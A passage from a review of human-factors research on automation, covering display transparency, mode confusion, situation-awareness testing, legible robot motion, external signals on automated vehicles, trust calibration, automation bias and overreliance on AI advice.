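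More information also slowed people in the second experiment of another study by Wright and colleagues, in which participants steered a team of soldiers between checkpoints. Those who saw reasons spent longer at each checkpoint than those who saw only the basic information, but they also used less fuel, so the extra time may have been worthwhile. Adding predictions didn't slow people further, but they used more fuel than with reasons alone.

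Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments from 2000 to early 2021 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Of 1,575 distinct articles, 17 qualified. About half of these were military, and eight used the SAT model. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The reviewers draw no such conclusion for people who only monitored, which is a serious gap because Bainbridge's argument is about those people. Results also varied with how well designers had built the extra information into the displays that people already used for their main task.

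Skraaning and Jamieson, whose study of degrees of automation found no trade-off, also tested transparency in a more realistic setting, with licensed nuclear operators in full-scope control room simulators. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021) reports clearer benefits from showing what individual automatic controllers were doing than from making a higher-level automatic agent transparent. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and performance in this kind of work,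 but not mental workload, and recommends transparency.

Brief reasons are a fairly safe addition to a display. Showing predictions and uncertainty helps with some tasks and hinders others, so a designer has to test them on the actual job.

### How to show uncertainty

Probabilities are easy to misread. A drone with a 95% chance of getting home is five times as likely to be lost as one with a 99% chance, but the two figures sound similar. Chen and colleagues conclude from studies with mixed results that ranges and graphics usually work better than a single number. In one study of automated air traffic control, coloured symbols showing the limits of uncertainty helped people more than the system's probability estimate. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

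They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That advice suits a commander choosing between plans, but it is more doubtful for a supervisor who has to catch failures, because "95% success" draws her attention away from them.

The coordinator mostly needs to know whether the worst value in the range crosses a limit, such as nightfall or the battery reserve. A bar showing the range, with a line marking the limit, would let her see this without doing any arithmetic.

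### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a command. Mode confusion arises when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. The Strasbourg crash may have begun this way, when the crew entered a number they intended as an angle.

The coordinator could make a similar mistake when she types 120 to set drone B's height. In one mode the software treats this as metres above the ground under the drone, and in another as metres above the take-off point. If she thinks the drone is in the first mode when it is in the second, and the ground rises 110 metres on the way, the drone will pass 10 metres above the hilltop instead of 120. She could make this mistake even if she knew the terrain perfectly.

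Nadine Sarter and David Woods explained in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) why automation had made mode errors more likely in cockpits. Designers had added modes to make the equipment more flexible, and each one gave pilots something else to keep track of. The equipment could also change modes without an immediate command, for example on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot who has touched nothing has little reason to suspect a change, so the typical error becomes failing to notice and step in rather than taking a wrong action.

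Displaying the automation's mode doesn't ensure that operators notice when it changes. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded where 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during an hour-long simulated flight. The pilots watched basic flight readings much more than the mode indications, and often missed automatic mode changes.

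The display should therefore show the mode where the operator is already looking. The height box should read "120 m above ground", and the words should change when the mode does. The NASA standard that Mavridou and colleagues draw on requires a robot to notify the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations, and an FAA standard requires a system to indicate whether it or the operator is expected to do a task. A useful notice would also give the cause and the next action, for example that drone B has lost its radio link and will fly home in 30 seconds. It is better to reserve notices for changes that alter what a command does, where the machine will go or who is in control, because people would soon learn to ignore them if every change were announced. The surest remedy is to have fewer modes, though designers are usually reluctant to remove features.

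### Testing a display before relying on it

Stowers's result suggests that asking operators whether they like a display is a weak test of it. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures what they know. The experimenter runs a scenario in a simulator, freezes it at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks operators what is happening and what will happen next. The experimenter then checks their answers against the simulator's records.

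The coordinator might have to say which drone is heading for the bridge, what mode it is in, why the software did not choose drone A, and whether drone B will reach its battery reserve before it gets home. The questions should come from an analysis of her job and vary from one freeze to the next so that she can't prepare. Comparing the scores of people using the old and new displays shows which kinds of knowledge have improved. Some freezes must follow a planted failure, such as a video feed stuck on an old image, so that the test also shows how well people understand the machine when it isn't working properly.

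To test shared situation awareness, the experimenter can also record the values the software is using at each freeze. If the coordinator is right and the software is wrong, she at least knows enough to correct it. The worst result is for both to have the same wrong answer, because nothing on the screen will prompt her to doubt it.

Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants SAGAT-style questions about a simulated robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. People who saw the robot's predictions scored highest on questions about its reasoning and about future outcomes, and also showing its uncertainty did not raise scores further. Scores on questions about its basic status did not differ between displays. Part of this result is nearly circular, because people who have just seen a prediction should be good at answering questions about what will happen. Harder questions would require them to combine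 facts, for example to work out whether drone B could still reach the family's house after photographing the bridge.

Another weakness of the method is that blanking the screen tests memory, while a good display spares people from having to remember things. A coordinator who can find the battery level in one second does not need to memorize it. The Situation Present Assessment Method, a rival technique, leaves the screen on and times the answers. Freezing the simulation also interrupts the work, and it has no equivalent in a real flood, which cannot be paused. People may also infer from the questions what the experimenter thinks is important, and so watch those things more closely for the rest of the session.

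Questions meant to measure situation awareness can fail to test what matters, as critics said of those in the nuclear study of degrees of automation. A person may also answer every question correctly and still do the wrong thing. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. The link therefore holds in many settings, but the count excludes any studies that found no link.

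A test should therefore also record how people perform, especially how long they take to notice a planted failure. If they regularly discover the failure only through its consequences, such as a drone that does not arrive, the display is inadequate even if they score well on SAGAT.

According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, central hospital monitors commonly show dozens of readings for several patients at once, which fragments the attention of the staff watching them. Reducing clutter by packing the same information into fewer symbols can create a different problem. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust, and they warn that users would have to memorise too many combinations, some of them almost identical. Symbols borrowed from different designs can also clash. A faded icon means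 unsuitable equipment in the drone design described above, but see-through icons meant uncertainty in Mercado's study. If a team used both on one screen, operators could not tell which meaning was intended.

The easiest way to check the screen is to write down every question operators ask aloud during a trial. If they keep asking what the machine is doing, why, or what it will do next, and have to phone a colleague or open another program to find out, the screen is missing that information.

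## Signalling what the machine will do next

Someone who reaches into the same box as a robot arm, or crosses the road in front of a driverless car, usually has only the machine itself to look at, not a supervisor's screen. They need to know where it is about to go so they can keep clear of it or time their own part of the job. Intent communication means the signals or movements that show what a machine will do next. This section covers movement first, because people read meaning into it whether or not the designer intended any.

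### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups that stand close together, and a worker has to fetch the ingredients for that cup. If the arm goes straight to the right-hand cup, its motion is *predictable*, because people who knew its target would expect that path. But for much of the way, the path looks almost the same as the one to the left-hand cup. If the arm swings out to the right first, the worker can tell sooner which cup it will take. That motion is *legible*, though less direct than she would have expected.

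Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found in experiments that legibility and predictability can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the two properties to handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the page, but a friend who opened their diary would expect to see their usual handwriting.

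Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. It gives every path a cost, which might simply be its length. To judge whether the arm is heading for a particular goal, take the cost of the path so far, add the cost of the best remaining path to that goal, and subtract the cost of the best direct path from the start. The result is the extra cost the robot would have incurred if that were its goal. The smaller the extra cost, the more probable the goal:

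P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp[−(*C* + *R* − *D*)]

Here P(*G*) is the probability the observer gave goal *G* beforehand, *C* is the cost so far, *R* is the lowest remaining cost to *G*, and *D* is the lowest cost from the start to *G*. Dividing each goal's value by the total for all goals gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the direct path to either cup has a cost of 10 and the worker thinks both cups are equally likely. The arm has moved at a cost of 4, with 6.5 remaining to the right-hand cup and 8.5 to the left-hand one, so the extra costs are 0.5 and 2.5. Since exp(−0.5) is 0.607 and exp(−2.5) is 0.082, the probability of the right-hand cup is 0.607 / 0.689, or about 88%. If the arm exaggerates its swing, the cost so far might be 4.5, with 6.5 remaining to the right-hand cup and 9.5 to the left-hand one. The extra costs are then 1 and 4, and the probability rises to about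 95%. The exaggerated swing makes the whole movement slightly longer but more than halves the chance that the worker guesses wrong at this point.

Her expectations matter too. If the robot has taken the left-hand cup all morning and she starts out nine times as confident that it will take that one again, the same two paths raise her confidence in the right-hand cup to only 45% and 69%. A robot therefore needs to move more clearly when it is about to break a routine than when it is about to repeat one.

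When software uses the formula to plan movements, nothing in it penalises a strange path, because the cost so far is the same for every goal and cancels out in the division. A planner that only maximised this probability could keep widening the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration made the goal clearer up to a point, after which people became confused and less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the planner may depart from the expected path. A designer has to find that limit by testing. The designer also has to know what observers count as efficient, which Dragan and Srinivasa call a key challenge.

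### Working beside a robot arm

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested the idea with 18 people and a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched coloured cups for tea orders while the participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The main test was the third of four orders, when two cups stood close together at the back of the table.

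Participants identified the correct cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The saving in total task time was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Video showed that some people worked out the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure, which cancelled some of the gain. They might stop doing this after a week with the robot, but the experiment was too short to tell. On the first order, when the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage.

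Functional motion did much worse than either alternative, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and picked the least legible. The result still shows what can happen when engineers plan only for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. Participants described the arm as searching, or even as trying to trick them.

The study is weaker evidence about safety because it measured how long participants took to guess correctly, not whether legible motion prevents collisions. Participants felt equally safe with legible and predictable motion, and most were comfortable working beside the erratic functional motion. The researchers suggest this comfort may reflect too much trust in a laboratory robot. A factory can't use people's comfort to judge whether they would move away in time.

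Twelve participants preferred the legible robot. They also tended to say its roundabout movement was what they would have expected. When 16 people online only watched videos, however, about 70% of their choices favoured the direct path. People seem to find a movement natural when it helps them do their job. Legible motion is worth the extra distance when someone must act on an early guess. If the worker already knows the next cup, or the cups are far apart, predictable motion is better because it won't surprise someone standing close by.

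### Showing the path in advance

A machine can also show its path before it moves, by projecting a line onto the floor or displaying one in a person's augmented-reality headset. A warehouse cart could show that it will turn left behind the shelves without having to swing wide. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) examines this kind of projection.

The length of the line determines how much warning it gives. Three metres of projected path give two seconds' notice of a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second, but only one second at twice the speed. The line should therefore lengthen as the cart speeds up. It should also cover at least the cart's stopping distance, because the cart cannot brake in time for someone who steps in front of it within that distance.

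A projected line shows only the cart's current plan. If a box falls in the way, the cart may replan and move into space that looked free a moment earlier. Sunlight or a pallet can hide the line from the person who most needs it, and a headset helps only the person wearing it. Bright projections can also distract people. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that projections and moving light strips may make pedestrians less aware of the surrounding traffic. So the cart still needs to detect people and stop for them, whatever it projects on the floor.

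### Displays on the outside of vehicles

Pedestrians often rely on eye contact or a wave from the driver, and an automated vehicle may have no driver to give one. Designers have proposed replacing these signals with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), such as light bars, written messages, projected crossings and robotic eyes. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications about eHMIs and found broad agreement on simple visual cues that make the vehicle's intent clear. Researchers still disagree about whether vehicles need such displays.

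One reason for doubt is that pedestrians mostly judge a vehicle by how it moves, such as whether it slows, stops or edges forward. Tran and colleagues report that in trials with a hidden driver, people largely judged an apparently driverless car the same way. A car can make its intention clearer by braking a little earlier than necessary, much as the robot arm swings wide, and pedestrians can understand this without learning a new symbol.

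Displays also tend to produce clearly positive results in virtual reality but mixed ones in tests with physical prototypes and staged encounters. Tran and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis because the studies used the same names for different measures, took place in very different settings and often left out effect sizes. Nobody can therefore give a trustworthy average for how many seconds a display saves, let alone how many collisions it prevents.

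Most studies have also involved one pedestrian and one vehicle. Ye and colleagues tested a harder case, in which 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed a virtual road with streams of automated cars in two lanes. Only the cars in one lane gave way. Some cars had no display, some displayed their own movement ("Braking" or "Driving"), and others displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). The researchers measured how long people waited and the time between a person leaving a car's path and the car reaching that point.

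| Displays on the cars | Average wait before crossing | Average safety margin in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Near lane only, car's movement | 8.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Near lane only, advice | 7.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Both lanes, car's movement | 15.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Both lanes, advice | 13.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Near lane movement, far lane advice | 14.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Near lane advice, far lane movement | 13.4 s | 1.4 s |

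When only the near lane had displays, people decided faster than with no displays but left smaller margins. When both lanes had displays, people waited longer than with none and still left smaller margins. The two combinations that mixed advice with descriptions of movement had average margins below 1.5 seconds, the researchers' threshold for a serious conflict.

A display could also draw people into the path of a different car. When far-lane cars showed a message and near-lane cars without displays kept going, the researchers judged that "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 participants and "Braking" misled only five. A pedestrian can easily take "Walk" to mean that the road is clear, but the display can indicate, at most, that its own car will stop.

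However, advice misled fewer people when the near-lane cars gave way and the cars in both lanes had displays. "Walk" on the near car then misled two people, compared with 13 or 14 for "Braking". With no display in the far lane, "Walk" had misled 19 people and "Braking" seven. The far display may have reminded people to check the second lane, which would explain why "Walk" misled fewer people with that display, but not why "Braking" misled more.

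The researchers also counted participants as "misled" if they spent less time looking at the oncoming cars, and less time waiting for them, than thresholds drawn from crossings where the yielding cars had no display. Those participants could still have judged the gap correctly. The safety margin is a more relevant measure, but the cars were virtual and posed no physical danger, and the participants were young and mostly postgraduates. The study is a good reason to test displays in traffic with several vehicles, but its percentages don't predict what would happen on a real street.

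Participants rated the advice as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions of movement, even though it misled far more of them in some arrangements. As with supervisors' screens, a design's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Describing the car's own action is more defensible, because the car can detect whether it is braking but can't reliably predict whether every other vehicle will stop.

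Wording doesn't help people who never notice the signal. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend making signals distinct from everything around them and sending them through different senses so that one doesn't mask another. They drew their advice from the literature and revised it after practitioners tried it, but did not test whether it prevents accidents. A sound might reach a blind pedestrian when a light bar would not, but ten cars chiming at a junction would be hard to tell apart.

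A message on a car also reaches people it wasn't meant for. A cyclist coming up behind might see "Walk" and not know whether it applied to her, and a child might not be able to read it. *eHMI for All* (2026) sensibly widens the usual experiment by testing displays in virtual reality with cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars as well as pedestrians.

Some field trials use real vehicles, but they can be very small. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) reports a trial in which 20 people in Japan met an automated vehicle that either gave way or kept going. An experimenter at the roadside operated the external display and watched for danger. Such a trial can show how people respond to a correct signal, but not whether the vehicle would choose the correct signal on its own. The trial was also unsuitable for people with impaired vision, who might have the most trouble with a visual display.

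Companies have started using external signals. Waymo has tried a roof display on its cars in the United States, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. These lights don't show whether the car is about to stop or carry on, which pedestrians also need to know. Most publicly documented automated vehicles in China seem to have no special external display.

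None of these studies of robots, projected paths or vehicles provides evidence that signalling lowers the accident rate. Operators of the deployed vehicles could eventually provide some by comparing similar cars on similar streets with the display on and off, probably over a very large number of journeys.

### Telling the machine, and checking that it has understood

People also have to make their own intentions clear to the machine. Engineers of human-machine teams often ask for three properties. *Observability* means that people can see the machine's status, intentions and knowledge. *Predictability* means that people can rely on the machine's behaviour when they plan their own, a broader meaning than the one used above for robot motion. *Directability* means that people and the machine can direct each other. In the tea experiment, the participant had to respond to the robot, but the design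 deliberately never required the robot to respond in return.

If the worker instead reaches first and the robot must take the other cup, its software can apply the same formula to the path of her hand. If it calculates an 88% probability that she is reaching for the right-hand cup, and the model is accurate, acting at once would be wrong about one time in eight. That may be acceptable if a mistake causes only a short pause, but not if it sends the arm into her hand. The designer should set the required probability for each action according to the harm a wrong guess could do, and make the robot wait or ask when the probability is too low. For dangerous actions, a button or a spoken command is safer than any guess from movement.

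The worker then needs to know what the robot has understood. A light on the cup it is about to take shows her its guess, so she can correct it before the arm moves, whereas a beep shows only that it has registered something. Pilots similarly repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers so that the controller can hear a mistake. If the worker touches the other cup to correct the robot, the light should move to that cup.

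Strangers in the street can't agree on signals beforehand. A pedestrian may stop at the kerb and wave a car on, but if the car stays still, she can't tell whether it has recognised the wave. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) links an external display to software that recognises intent, which could in principle let the car confirm that it has. The confirmation would still have to show whom it was for. If two people are waiting and the car lights up a symbol meaning "I have seen you", both may step out when the car has detected only one of them.

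## Matching trust to the machine's reliability

A signal or display helps only if people believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) traces both kinds of mistake partly to a mismatch between people's trust and what the machine can do.

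Trust here means the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is well *calibrated* when its level matches the machine's capability. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust varies with differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a machine that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver might trust her car to stay in its lane but not to brake for pedestrians (functional specificity), and trust it less in fog (temporal specificity).

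People's trust in a machine needs to match its reliability in each situation, not just on average. Suppose a navigation aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in fog, and the weather is clear three days out of four. The aid is then right 85% of the time overall. A navigator who always expects 85% is perfectly calibrated over the year but will trust the aid too much in fog.

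### Measuring reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but rely on it anyway because they are too busy to do the job by hand. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor way to predict whether people will catch a machine's errors. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

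Asking people whether their own trust is well calibrated is even less useful, because someone who trusts a machine too much will normally think they trust it the right amount. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had to rely on this method because the study did not measure how well the system performed.

It is better to count both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure both, and adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Experimenters should report the two rates together, since anyone can improve one of them by accepting or rejecting all advice.

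They should also record what people would have answered without the machine, because someone who gives the same wrong answer as the machine may have made the same mistake on their own. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) deals with this by looking at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and counting, for example, how often people kept a correct answer when the AI's was wrong.

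### Why general distrust doesn't help

Suppose Ines and Tom work at a timber yard, where they must label each of 100 doubtful beams as sound or cracked. The software that advises them is correct on 80 of the beams. Because there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong one always leaves the right one.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
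| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 30% |
| Beams labelled correctly | 76 + 6 = 82 | 64 + 14 = 78 |

Tom is more sceptical throughout. He catches eight more of the software's errors than Ines but rejects 12 more of its right answers, and he does worse than if he had accepted everything. Because the software gives four right answers for every wrong one, extra suspicion helps only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong answers more than four times as much as for right ones. Tom's rejection rate is 40 percentage points higher than Ines's for wrong answers and 15 points higher for right ones, a ratio of less than three. If the software were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19.

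Ines would gain much more by learning to recognise the software's mistakes. If she still accepted 76 right answers but only six wrong ones, she would label 90 beams correctly.

The score counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose the software's mistakes are mostly missed cracks, which could bring down a roof, while Tom's needless rejections mostly scrap sound beams. If accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Tom's caution is the better policy.

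### Why people stop trusting alarms

Now suppose the yard also scans every beam, and the scanner beeps when it detects a dangerous hidden crack. One beam in 1,000 has such a crack. The scanner detects 99% of them and also beeps for 5% of sound beams. The probability that a beep is true is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. In 100,000 beams, the scanner beeps for 99 of the 100 cracked ones and for 4,995 sound ones.

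The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99% detection even though a beep almost never means a crack. The workers will soon learn this, and their distrust of the beeps is well calibrated. If a manager tells them to treat every beep as a probable crack, they would have to believe something false to comply.

The yard could raise the threshold so the scanner needs stronger evidence before it beeps. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.5% of sound beams but lowers detection to 90%. About 15% of beeps are then true, but the scanner misses ten cracked beams per 100,000 scanned instead of one.

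A graded alarm uses both thresholds. The scanner beeps when the evidence passes the higher one and shows an amber light when it passes only the lower one. About 15% of the beeps are still correct, and the amber light catches nine of the ten cracked beams that the beep misses. But the light also comes on for about 4,500 uncracked beams. The graded alarm works if workers can set the amber-lit beams aside for a slower test. If nobody has time to run the tests, workers will learn to ignore the light, and the alarm will be no more useful than the high threshold alone.

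Moving a threshold only trades one error for the other, but better evidence can improve the tradeoff. If the yard added a second scanner with the same error rates and stopped the line only when both beeped, about 28% of stops would be justified and only two cracked beams would get through. This assumes the scanners' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they are the same model.

### Confidence, explanations and deciding first

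A machine can help people spot its errors by showing its confidence in each answer, as long as that confidence rises and falls with its accuracy. Suppose the timber software shows 95% confidence for 60 of the doubtful beams and 57.5% for the other 40, and is right that often in each group. It still gets 80 right overall (57 + 23). If Ines can label 70% of those 40 beams correctly, she should follow the software on the 60 and use her own judgment on the 40, which would give her 85 right answers (57 + 28). If she can label only 55% correctly, she should accept all the software's answers. If the software showed 80% for every beam, the figure would be accurate on average but wouldn't help her decide which answers to trust.

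*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared displays of confidence and explanations with designs that make people think first. In an online study, 199 people saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

In the two simple designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestions and an explanation, which listed the ingredients it had recognised and how much carbohydrate each swap would save. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three designs used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think. Depending on the design, people had to answer before they saw the advice, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

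| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Simple designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The explanations did little to protect people from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, which people could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph. People working alone found the right ingredient in about half of these meals, but with the AI's explained advice they found it in only 8%. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't check its content. Reasons did help people reject bad plans in the drone experiment described earlier, but those participants also had outside information that contradicted the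 plan.

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance without improving the overall score. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the questions it got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. So forcing seems to have made people better at catching the AI's errors but also a little more likely, like Tom, to reject its correct answers.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. The confidence display made no significant difference either. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their performance on the complete task rose from 2% to 11%, while the improvement for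 other people, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

Unlike the alternatives, having people decide before they see the machine's answer leaves a record of their own answers. An employer can use those records to see whether reviewers still know the job and which of the machine's errors they would have caught alone. Deciding first takes longer, so it probably makes most sense for decisions where an error would be serious.

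### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

A machine can also monitor what people do and warn them only when they seem to rely on it too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone do the inspection or checked the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm cut this to 50%. People who checked the pictures themselves were right more than 80% of the time throughout.

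Everyone could hear the storm and see an indicator of the drone's current reliability. The group with no prompts inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant difference. Another group got a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", after choosing the drone at least twice in three checkpoints when inspecting by hand would have been better. This group inspected 63% by hand in the storm. A warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes had smaller effects, none significantly different from no prompt.

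The written prompt also improved sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people and drone together distinguished damaged roads from sound ones, where zero is chance. Sensitivity was 0.92 with the prompt and 0.38 without it. Accuracy was 72% with the prompt and 60% without it, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants, who steered the drone off the route and ran out of time.

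The bigger difficulty is that the software must detect when the person would do better than the machine. Okamura and Yamada knew this because they controlled the drone's reliability. A real drone might not detect that fog has made it unreliable. If it could, it could often hand the inspection to the person without waiting for her to make the wrong choice twice. A prompt makes more sense when she may have a good reason to keep using the machine, such as a heavy workload. People will also ignore the prompt, as they would any alarm, if it is usually wrong.

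Later methods are designed to show fewer prompts. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which shows confidence information based on a prediction of how it would affect the person's reliance. One aim is to spare people from constantly watching an indicator.

### Practising with planted failures

Telling people that a machine can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. A software aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

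The students then worked for 100 minutes, and 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Among the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the warned group had learned more from one real miss than from the warning.

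For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. Practice with missed alarms didn't help here, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, split almost equally between the two groups. In Lee and See's terms, the trust of the students who had practised with missed alarms had functional specificity, because they had learned to doubt the alarm but still believed the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but didn't make them watch for missed alarms. Training should therefore include a failure of each main function.

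Some of the students who made the wrong repair had checked too little, but a fifth of them had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. More checking would not have helped that fifth, who needed either to understand what the readings meant or to give them more weight than the aid's answer.

The study analyzed only 23 students and tested them on the same day as the failures, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, also found that failures affect people more strongly than correct advice does, which suggests that occasional refreshers might help a lot. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The wrong repairs fit that conclusion, but the missed alarms suggest that targeted practice can at least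 get people to keep watching.

### Whether people and AI decide better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with AI. It is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. The meta-analysis expresses effects in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

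People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Most of the tasks were decisions between fixed options, and on these the shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create content, people with AI did better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

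It mattered most who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI alone beat people, adding people made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (−0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
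| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to trust their own judgment. This is plausible, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling software that is better at it.

Displays of confidence and explanations made no significant difference across the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should pay less attention to them and more to dividing the work. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Their recommendation seems a bit strong, because the experiments with explanations differed from those without in many other ways, and helpful and harmful displays can cancel out in an average. The results varied enormously, and the factors the researchers examined explain only some of the variation.

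The meta-analysis has other limits that matter more for safety. It excludes tasks that people or AI cannot do alone. It measures average performance, so an error that kills someone may count no more than a trivial one. The experiments also predate current AI systems. As AI improves, adding a person will probably lower average accuracy on more tasks. The case for keeping a person would then depend on whether that person can recognise rare errors with severe consequences.

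### Advice from language models

Trust in a large language model is harder to calibrate than trust in a bird classifier, which does one job with measurable accuracy. A chatbot answers questions about medicine, law and cooking in the same fluent tone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that this fluency may worsen automation bias.

People now often begin with high trust. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' reliance on a language model was 83% in the first round, and the study as a whole found little sign that reliance rose with experience. Without feedback, the model changed people's minds 89% of the time if they had been unsure of their answer and 44% if they had been very confident. Among participants who learned that the model had argued for a false answer in four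 straight rounds, it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure but only 21% of those who were very confident, which was not significantly more than chance.

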